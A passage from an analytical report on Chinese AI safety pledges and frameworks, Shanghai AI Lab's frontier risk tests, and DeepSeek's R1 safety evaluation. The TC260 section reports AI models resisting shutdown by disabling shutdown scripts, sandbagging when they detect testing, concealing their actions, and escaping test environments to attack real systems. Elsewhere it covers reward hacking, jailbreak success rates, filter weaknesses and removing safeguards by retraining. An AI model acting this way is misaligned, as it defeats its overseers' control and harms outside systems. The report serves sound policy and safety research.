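Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek had refused to renew its promise six months after R1 made it famous, that would support the charge of recklessness.

A reader called the article "highly misleading" in a reply beneath it. The reader said the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which no company had signed yet because it set out future tasks. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed, in July 2025, how they were carrying out the original pledge.

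The companies launched the 2024 pledge, and their names follow its text. The members of CnAISDA launched the 2025 framework, and CnAISDA's founding members are universities, laboratories and think tanks. The framework's published text lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it isn't a sign that DeepSeek withdrew. CAICT's January 2026 report treats the framework as a separate document that CAICT led, and gives a number of signatories only for the 2024 pledge. Those 22 signatories are the original 17, including DeepSeek, and five that joined later.

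But the text consists of seven commitments and calls itself a code of conduct, so "work plan" describes it poorly. CAICT added to the confusion by announcing that it would implement the framework with the "signing companies", although it had published no company signatures for it. It is unclear whether companies that signed the 2024 text had also accepted the new promise to prevent misuse.

### What the companies disclosed

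The pledge has no timeline, but CAICT later asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. Concordia AI read this request as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

CAICT and the AIIA put the results on a public website in July. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, 18 companies disclosed 43 typical practices under the six commitments. These cover areas such as safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

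The report doesn't name the 18 companies that disclosed something, so it can't confirm the reader's claim about DeepSeek. The claim is plausible, though, because only five of the 22 signatories were newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 must have been among the 18.

The disclosures are weak evidence about any one company. Concordia AI described them as brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices, without detailed insight into what individual companies do. The 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, an average of between two and three each. A reader could learn from them that Chinese companies red-team their models, but not what a given company tested a given model for or what it found.

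Nobody had checked the disclosures either. CAICT writes in the report that future testing, for example by third parties, could ensure that what companies disclose is true and effective. It had already mentioned testing as a next step in July 2025. The disclosures also don't distinguish practices companies adopted because of the pledge from those they already had, so they can't show that signing changed any company's conduct.

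*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (South China Morning Post, September 2025) reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks, citing a person familiar with the matter. It added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the findings of such evaluations. If the source was right, DeepSeek was more careful than its critics assumed, and its disclosures under the pledge had not made this clear.

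CAICT's report shows more clearly what CAICT considers good practice, because it gives examples from companies. It includes many Chinese examples on security. Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into the platform. China Mobile issued internal guidance on AI security risks.

The report also advises companies to set their own red lines and to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. Its example of red lines is Alibaba's compliance requirements for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risk is OpenAI, which sorts models into four risk levels and, as CAICT describes it, deploys only those in the lower levels. CAICT also uses examples from Western organisations, including Anthropic and Apollo Research, to show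 how to test whether a model deceives its evaluators.

CAICT may have chosen OpenAI as its example of a limit on frontier risk because OpenAI's framework is well known. But it did not use a Chinese company as an example, even though 13 months had passed since the pledge and it had disclosures from 18 companies.

### Singer's reading and Colville's

Singer and Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, disagree about what the signatories meant by *anquan*. Singer sees "a surprising consensus" among leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards, and expects the pledge to influence regulation because earlier AIIA recommendations did. Colville calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". He argues that the Chinese state and the companies both understand AI safety primarily as political security.

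Colville's main evidence is a set of standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025 and put into effect that November. The standards require developers to filter their training data, label data by standard methods, and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and endangering national security, top the list. Colville accepts that some of the other risks match international standards.

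Developers also have to red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions have to cover every kind of content the service generates and every language it supports. Commitment II also requires red-teaming, but under the standards developers use it largely to check for forbidden output.

Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Colville infers that the signatories knew about the standards when they promised to test their models for *anquan*, and that the standards are probably a fair guide to what they meant by the word.

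He illustrates violations with sample questions that a key body in the drafting process helped create. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and democratisation in Taiwan as undermining national unity. Some academic research and public art count as possible "terrorism and extremism". The samples are weaker evidence than the standards themselves because they came out as a commercial supplement that developers do not have to use.

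Colville then tried the approach on three models whose developers had signed the pledge. He asked each one, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve traditional cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but also praised government initiatives. When he asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened.

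He reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider and still got the stock answer, which suggests that the political limits are part of the model and not just a filter on DeepSeek's own website. A handful of questions can't establish how often this happens, but the answers show that signatories had put real work into content control.

In September 2025 another signatory, Huawei, joined Zhejiang University in presenting DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's model. Jackson (2025) reported in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that it was meant to avoid toxic speech, incitement to illegal behaviour and politically sensitive content.

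### Testing both readings on the text

The pledge's wording supports Colville less than the models' behaviour does. The pledge contains nothing about core socialist values, national unity or politically sensitive content. Its testing priorities are reasoning and reliability in fields such as medicine and law, so a company that tested its model only with the 2,000 political questions would not have kept Commitment II. Two of the six commitments are about protecting data and infrastructure.

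The absence of political terms doesn't refute him, however, because Chinese law already required content testing and CAICT had no need to put it in a voluntary text. Companies may also count the legally required tests toward the pledge.

Colville's argument depends on treating the pledge and the standards as parts of one programme, but they came from different institutions. The Cyberspace Administration, which he places under the party's propaganda department, released the standards. The pledge came from CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, whose main interest is getting companies to build and use AI. The ten companies that helped with the standards would have had good reason to do so whatever they thought the pledge meant, because the Cyberspace Administration decides whether they can launch a chatbot. CAICT's request for progress reports also counts against him, because it referred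 companies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is about catastrophic risk and would make little sense as guidance on censorship.

CAICT's safety work does, however, include content control. Its report describes a safety benchmark that the AIIA runs with more than 30 organisations, using over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. The benchmark's original categories were "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics, and CAICT explains that the tests help companies stay within compliance limits. A Chinese company can therefore use "red line" for a rule about content, while a Western laboratory would use it for a dangerous capability. CAICT expanded the benchmark in 2025, and its five dimensions are now "frontier", content, protection, applications and scenarios.

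Singer's claim that the pledge drew on the Seoul text is well supported, because the two documents share wording. His claim of a consensus on safeguards is harder to defend. The signatories agreed to have safety teams, test their models and be open about them, but a bank or a carmaker might promise the same. They did not agree on which dangers would be serious enough to stop a release, the question Clark's complaint about DeepSeek raises.

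The text fits a third reading better than either of these, in which the pledge is a sincere effort to manage everyday risks but was never a strong answer to accusations about bioweapons or loss of control. Most of the text is about making AI products reliable and protecting them from attack, which are the concerns of a ministry that wants businesses to adopt AI. CAICT's report also focuses on business use, with separate chapters on finance, healthcare, transport, energy and telecoms.

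Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments around the Paris summit, and MLex reported that two did, 01.AI and MiniMax. Both had already signed the industry pledge. The other 14 original signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, have made only the industry pledge, which sets no thresholds. The domestic pledge may have made it easier for companies to join the international one, but it may also have given them a reason not to.

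There is more evidence for his expectation about regulation. In March 2025 a technical committee under the industry ministry published draft plans for standards on governance capabilities, infrastructure security, data security and model security, among other subjects. These are close to the headings of the pledge. The committee planned to finish the standards in two to three years and issued an official guide to them in July 2025. CAICT has also started work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems throughout their life cycle, with requirements for how a company organises its staff, runs its processes and controls risks. Commitment I covers much the same subjects.

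The pledge may not have caused any of this. The ministry set up the committee in December 2024, the month the companies signed, so both may have come from a single plan. Either way, the companies had promised to do things that their ministry was preparing to standardise. That made signing easier. It also gave them an incentive to keep these promises, which the Seoul Commitments never did.

The pledge's gap on severe risks may close. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the dangers of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology.

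## The frontier risk frameworks published in China

The 2025 Commitments Framework contains no thresholds. In the same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the institutions that presented it, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. This second framework sets two kinds of threshold for severe risks and calls on developers to suspend a model that crosses the higher one. The laboratory also tested 18 models using this method and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

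These documents cover much of what Clark said DeepSeek lacked, including tests for help with biological weapons. But Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, not one of the companies that American developers accuse of recklessness. It can't stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model, and neither company has to follow its framework. The Chinese state has its own framework, which a standards committee has updated every September since 2024. It isn't binding either, although in 2026 regulators began to write rules about some of the risks it covers.

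### How the laboratory's framework works

A developer following the laboratory's framework goes through six stages, which AI45Lab's *Publications* page lists as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

The framework sorts severe risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Shanghai AI Lab chose seven areas to test, drawn from every category except accidents: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

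The laboratory uses red lines and yellow lines as thresholds. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome, and crossing it serves as an early warning.

The developer judges how close a model is to either line by considering three things together: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, defines all three. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the regulations that apply and any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards.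 Developers should pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which most directly determine whether a harmful outcome is possible.

A model's risk depends on how it is deployed as well as on its abilities. A model that can write working attack code is less dangerous on a security company's closed network than on a public download site, because far fewer people can misuse it and someone monitors those who try.

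The developer then places the model in one of three zones. The companion document keeps the zones but adapts the treatment to open-weight models.

| Zone | Requirement in the 2025 framework | Recommendation for open-weight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, provided that even a maliciously retrained copy would pose an acceptable risk |
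| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers or through the developer's own servers |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has reduced the risk | Suspension or postponement of the release; if the weights are already public, other organisations have to limit the damage |

The red zone resembles the promise to halt in the Seoul Commitments. Under the Seoul text, it should also be possible to assess a breach. That is harder here because Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the dimensions instead of a separate test for each. The framework has specific red lines for areas such as cyber offence and biology, but two careful evaluators could still disagree about which zone a model belongs in.

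### Biology, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A plausible threat source is a group that wants to make one but lacks the laboratory skills. Written protocols often fail in practice, and an amateur who can't work out why may get no further. The bottleneck capability is then the kind of troubleshooting an experienced colleague could provide.

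Shanghai AI Lab tested for this by asking models to find errors in biological laboratory protocols, reasoning that a model good at this task could significantly lower the technical barriers to developing a complex weapon. It also measured how much the models knew about hazardous biology, how well they reasoned about it, and how readily they refused to share what they knew. It ran a parallel test for chemistry.

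The tests show what a model can do and whether it refuses, but not who would use it, what else those people would need, or who might notice them. Answering those questions requires threat modelling, which means working out in detail how an attack could happen. The laboratory reported that it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

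For a yellow-zone model, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control deployment. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 edition of the laboratory's framework relies on checking users' identity, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. All of these measures require the developer to control access. Yet 13 of the 18 models the laboratory tested were open-weight: all eight Chinese models, four from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. If those 13 were in the yellow zone, their developers had already given up the control they needed to meet the framework's requirements.

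The laboratory could test these models only after their developers had released them. To avoid the problem, DeepSeek or Meta would have had to run the same analysis before publishing the weights, and critics accuse DeepSeek of failing to do so.

### What the two rounds of tests found

The first round ended on 10 July 2025. The eight Chinese models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the nine American ones from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The remaining model was Mistral's.

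Shanghai AI Lab first tested general ability on 12 benchmarks. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched OpenAI's o4-mini on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, both scoring 86.7%. It did worse on the two benchmarks the lab classed as agentic, scoring 50.3% against o4-mini's 61.2% on GAIA, which tests AI assistants on multi-step tasks, and 47.9% against 62.9% on problems from a programming olympiad. This gap is relevant to severe risks because a model has to carry out a long series of steps to attack a network or copy itself to another computer.

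The second round, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 newer models and ended on 31 January 2026. Version 1.5 of the paper has new experiments in five of the seven areas.

| Risk area | Round 1, July 2025 | Round 2, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Models solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those needing long planning or complex reverse engineering |
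| Biological and chemical | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | No new experiments |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models significantly more persuasive |
| Strategic deception | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow | Flawed data making up 1–5% of the training examples was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
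| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that built up their own memory and tools still exploited flaws in their goals and reused unsafe tools |
| Self-replication | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow | New test in which an agent faces repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion | No zone assigned | No new experiments |

No model crossed a red line in the first round. In their headline findings, the researchers distinguished reasoning models from others, and newer models from older ones, but not Chinese models from American ones. They found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newly released models. These findings support the view that severe risks rise with general ability wherever a model comes from. They don't show that Chinese and American developers take equal care, because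 care includes what a developer did before release.

The first comparison also left out some of the strongest American models. The laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not the more powerful Claude Opus 4, and it tested o4-mini, the small model in OpenAI's series. The results may therefore have understated the capabilities and risks of the American companies' models.

American developers usually test for dangerous ability in AI research by measuring how much a model can speed up the work, as Anthropic did when it had R1 optimise another model's training. In this area, Shanghai AI Lab instead tested for a model that appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing a different one. The green result is some reassurance about that kind of deception but little evidence of how much the models could accelerate AI research.

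The second round covered more of the Chinese industry. Its eight Chinese models came from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and its five American ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But it included no model from DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the recklessness charge. Liu and colleagues still name DeepSeek when describing their selection, in a sentence that seems to be left over from the first report.

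For cyber offence, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges to measure how much a model could help a human attacker. Models with stronger reasoning succeeded more often, but models tended to solve a challenge at the first attempt or not at all, because they rarely corrected a strategy that had failed. To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone, the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their benchmark, which now has 32 environments.

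The researchers also tested a training method that cut models' opinion shifts under manipulation by up to 62.36% without reducing their general abilities. Reminding an agent to behave safely was much less effective, giving only superficial protection against the unsafe habits it had acquired. They found that agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not necessarily become less safe.

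### Clark's reading and the limits of the tests

Clark, who criticised DeepSeek in testimony to Congress, praised the laboratory's first report in his newsletter, Import AI, as evidence that Chinese and Western researchers study many of the same risks and reach similar findings. This doesn't contradict his testimony, because he praised the laboratory for testing other organisations' models and criticised DeepSeek for not disclosing tests of its own. But his praise makes it harder to extend the charge of recklessness from particular companies to Chinese AI research as a whole.

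The researchers didn't repeat the biological and chemical experiments in the second round, although the first round had left the most doubt in those areas. The two reports therefore leave it unclear whether the Chinese models of early 2026 had crossed the yellow line for biology.

In the second round, the researchers also measured persuasion by having models try to change other models' opinions. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results may not apply to humans.

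Testing a model as its developer released it also gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could do with open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should simulate tampering before a developer publishes the weights, for example by retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible.

Concordia AI has since begun more regular tests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, so it fills part of the gap in the laboratory's second round. Concordia AI built it partly because developers' assessments of their own models are not standardised or independently verified.

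In May 2026, Concordia AI reported platform results showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results cover developers from several countries, so they are evidence about the industry in general, not just Chinese companies.

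### The state's framework

The government's document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, produces it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also requires chatbots to pass content tests. TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, with contributions from research institutes and companies, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported.

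Its treatment of loss of control has changed with each version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, compares the first two. In the 2024 version, loss of control "could not be ruled out". A future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2025, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence before any of this happened. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

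TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a panel on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" that had already occurred, according to industry reports. Some models refused users' instructions to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last example resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

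Chinese models can do similar things. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control. It calls for research towards shared principles on catastrophic risks. It notes that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot send a fix to every copy. This is close to the Western criticism of DeepSeek's releases, though a Chinese regulator supervised this document. TC260 criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules.

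Chinese officials may not give loss of control as much priority as these passages suggest. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. CNA, which carried the same Reuters report as The Straits Times, described Chinese policymakers as treating AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

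The framework also serves aims that have little to do with catastrophic risk. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. It also lists foreign export controls that could cut China off from chips, software and services as a safety risk. A Western safety framework would be unlikely to include a trade restriction, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

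The government also uses the framework to seek legitimacy abroad, as it did with CAICT's industry pledge. On 15 September 2026, the day after TC260 released version 3.0, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework and called for global governance of AI with the United Nations in the main role.

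### How much force the state framework has

The American law firm Haynes Boone described the first version as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is still not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He also said that companies that follow it would earn more trust from consumers and users.

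A Chinese company has some reason to follow the framework even without a legal duty, because the Cyberspace Administration, which guides the drafting, also decides whether the company may launch a chatbot. But this kind of pressure is hard for outsiders to see. If a regulator privately told a company to delay a model because the model had resisted shutdown, foreign critics would probably never hear of it, and the public record would look the same as if it had never happened.

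The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explained it more modestly, as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence through TC260's annual updates without rushing to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI. The two readings are compatible, since a regulator can try out an idea in guidance before deciding whether to enforce it.

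### Rules for AI agents

The 2026 measures on AI agents support Carnegie's expectation. Agents can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, so their mistakes can do damage before a person notices. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Developers should also guard against data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system weaknesses. Users should know about the decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

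These requirements are more practical than anything on agents in the industry pledge. A developer could build a way to interrupt an agent, and a tester could check whether it works. But "improve" sets no minimum, so a developer whose agents are hard to stop could still claim to be improving.

China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard would matter more than the May policy if it included tests that agents must pass, because regulators could then act against products that failed. Reuters gave no date for the standard and no details of its contents.

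Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, said on 1 September 2026 that frontier models escaping test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance. Western safety researchers raise a similar concern, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. According to The Standard, China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

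### Whether any duty depends on capability

SemiAnalysis, an American chip and AI research firm, objects that no Chinese rule ties binding duties to a model's capabilities. Such a rule would, for example, place extra requirements on the developer of a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

The state framework does not meet this test. TC260 recommends grading risks by the setting in which people use an AI system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and matching safeguards to the grade. The scheme therefore takes capability into account, but it is voluntary.

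Registration and content testing are mandatory for public chatbots whether the underlying model is strong or weak. A revision of China's cybersecurity law mentions AI, but Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and doesn't directly address misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The newsletter interpreted the revision as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

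The agent rules are the best counterexample, because they depend on a capability: whether a system can act on its own. But they classify systems by type of product rather than level of danger. They cover a simple agent that books train tickets, but not a chatbot that has expert knowledge of pathogens and only answers questions. The recklessness charge is mainly about models like that chatbot.

SemiAnalysis's objection was therefore still sound in late 2026, at least for biological and chemical weapons, though the mandatory standard could weaken it for AI agents. The comparison with Western law is mixed. California's law lets large developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to publish a framework, and China has no equivalent requirement.

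### Frameworks by the companies themselves

No Chinese company is known to have published a frontier safety framework of its own. METR's December 2025 list includes none, although one may have appeared since.

The nearest known equivalent is the companion document by Tse and colleagues from November 2026. Three of its eight contributors work at Zhipu, so a Chinese developer's name appears on a text that sets red lines and calls for suspending release when a model crosses one. The document is more demanding than anything in the industry pledge. But its recommendations are for developers in general, and Zhipu does not promise in the text to follow them.

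The recommendations deal directly with Zhipu's business of releasing open weights. They distinguish four groups who might misuse a model, from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Each group can rely on the work of the others. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download without special skill.

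The authors therefore argue that developers should set a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for one they keep on their own servers, and should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining. Current safeguards offer little protection against retraining. Researchers have defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, according to the authors, though a user can still supply a model with dangerous information later.

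They make an exception for models that add little to the risk. A release that copies abilities that are cheap and easy to find elsewhere needs only light checks, while a model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most thorough evaluation and an outside audit. Developers of weaker open models could use this argument to defend sparse testing. It would favour DeepSeek in the case of the original R1, since Anthropic itself concluded that R1 posed no materially new national-security risk. But a developer can't know that its model adds little risk without first testing it.

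The document also leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies, because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. It does adopt the red lines of the laboratory's framework, including one for loss of control, so a developer that followed both documents would still have to test for it.

Zhipu had already moved in this direction before the document appeared. The document cites Zhipu's August 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Zhipu referred to dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities could serve harmful ends, and gave vetted security partners access first. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This is roughly what the framework recommends for the yellow zone.

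The staged release is stronger evidence of care than a signature, because an open-weight developer that delays its weights loses time in a competitive market. The account comes from Zhipu, though, and the framework does not specify which zone the model was in or what result would have kept the weights private. Concordia AI's newsletter also reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had taken measures to curb cyber offence in Kimi. Neither company has tied these steps to a published threshold. Zhipu could tie its own steps to one by adopting the document it helped write as company policy, which would also give it most of the framework it promised in Seoul.

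## DeepSeek's R1 paper in Nature and its safety evaluation

DeepSeek is not known to have published a safety framework of its own. Its main public evidence of attention to safety is a set of test results. On 10 September 2025, in written answers submitted eleven weeks after his testimony, Clark complained that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing it did, if any. On 17 September, the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's account of how it built R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The paper's supplement includes a safety report of about 11 pages, which partly addressed Clark's complaint.

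The Nature paper also gave R1's critics better numbers than they had before. When DeepSeek combined harmful questions with jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. The rate fell to 4.3% with a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own servers but doesn't include with the downloadable model.

### From preprint to journal article

DeepSeek first described R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint posted online without outside review when the model came out in January. Its contents list has sections on the training method, benchmark scores, failed experiments and future work, but none on safety. The benchmarks measure mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing.

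DeepSeek did mention one problem that safety researchers also study, "reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for training R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, with fixed rules (such as checking whether a program passes its tests) instead of having a second AI model grade the answers. In the preprint, DeepSeek presented this as an engineering choice to get good results.

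DeepSeek signed the industry pledge a month before the preprint came out, but the preprint had no safety section. This did not breach the pledge, which doesn't specify where a company must explain its models' limitations. Still, the preprint was an obvious place to report any red-teaming results.

DeepSeek submitted the manuscript to *Nature* on 14 February 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). Eight reviewers commented over several rounds. Yu Wu, who leads DeepSeek's work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), answered them. *Nature* published the exchange in full.

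Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to the reviewers' comments by clarifying what kinds of data it had used in training and how safe the model was. It also toned down language that made R1 sound human. In the preprint, DeepSeek had described an "aha moment" in which a model stopped partway through a problem and reconsidered its approach. The newspaper found that DeepSeek's replies to the reviewers explained how it evaluated its models for risks and kept test questions out of the training data.

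The dates in the safety report also suggest that DeepSeek did some of the work during the review. It took some of its scores from a public website in April 2025, two months after it submitted the manuscript. One of the models it compared with R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out only in late February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before it released R1, but this comparison can't have informed the decision to release it. The journal's review process seems to have led DeepSeek to publish a detailed account of how its model responded to harmful requests, which the pledge had not done.

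### The filter around the model

DeepSeek's official services run R1 with what the company calls a risk control system. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords common in sensitive conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model from December 2024, with instructions to check the answer against 11 standards. The system then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

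Most of the standards concern content. They forbid discrimination, profanity, invented personal information, unverified investment tips, and predictions of earthquakes or stock-market crashes. One requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. Another bars instructions for bypassing network restrictions, which in China would include the controls that block foreign websites. The closest the standards come to catastrophic risk is a ban on advice about illegal activities, which lists weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking alongside gambling and drugs.

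This gives some support to Colville's view that Chinese companies understand AI safety largely as content control. The instructions never mention core socialist values, but the rule about local policies would cover them. However, much of the list would look ordinary in an American chatbot's content policy.

The keyword step is a weak point because V3 never reviews a dangerous exchange if the question avoids the listed words. DeepSeek published V3's instructions in full but only described the keyword list, so outsiders can't judge how easy the list would be to evade.

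### Six public benchmarks

DeepSeek first compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and its own V3 on six public sets of test questions. Simple Safety Tests covers subjects such as scams, child abuse and suicide. BBQ tests for bias about age, religion, race and similar characteristics. A set from Anthropic's own red-teaming includes hate speech, violence and deception. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Do-Not-Answer covers 61 types of risk. The sixth set is HarmBench, from which Cisco's researchers drew their 50 prompts.

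DeepSeek copied the scores for the first four tests from HELM, an evaluation website at Stanford University, and ran the other two tests itself. A higher score means safer answers. When a company's filter blocked a question, DeepSeek counted that as a safe response.

With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0%, slightly ahead of Claude (94.6%), o1 (93.6%) and GPT-4o (92.2%). This average is a weak measure of how well each company guards its model. On the five benchmarks other than HarmBench, the six models' averages all lie between 95.6% and 97.8%, so those tests barely distinguish the models.

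HarmBench was the only test that separated the models. R1 scored 89.3% on it with the filter and 35.0% without, while GPT-4o scored 72.7% and Claude, o1 and Qwen2.5 scored between 83% and 84%. DeepSeek also gives R1's average across the tests without the filter as 85.9%, but only the HarmBench score changes in that calculation. The average therefore falls by only about nine points when the filter is removed, which obscures the 54-point drop on HarmBench.

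The supplement also gives a HarmBench score for R1 without the filter and with the model's written reasoning hidden. This score was 58.0%, 23 points higher than with the reasoning included. R1 apparently often wrote harmful material in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. Anyone who runs the model can read that reasoning.

DeepSeek attributed R1's poor score on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property. For instance, R1 supplied the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, instead of refusing. Such answers probably explain part of the gap between R1 and Claude. But R1 without the filter scored 48 points below Claude, so copyright questions would have to make up nearly half the benchmark to explain the whole gap, and DeepSeek describes copyright as one of HarmBench's four parts.

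### DeepSeek's own questions

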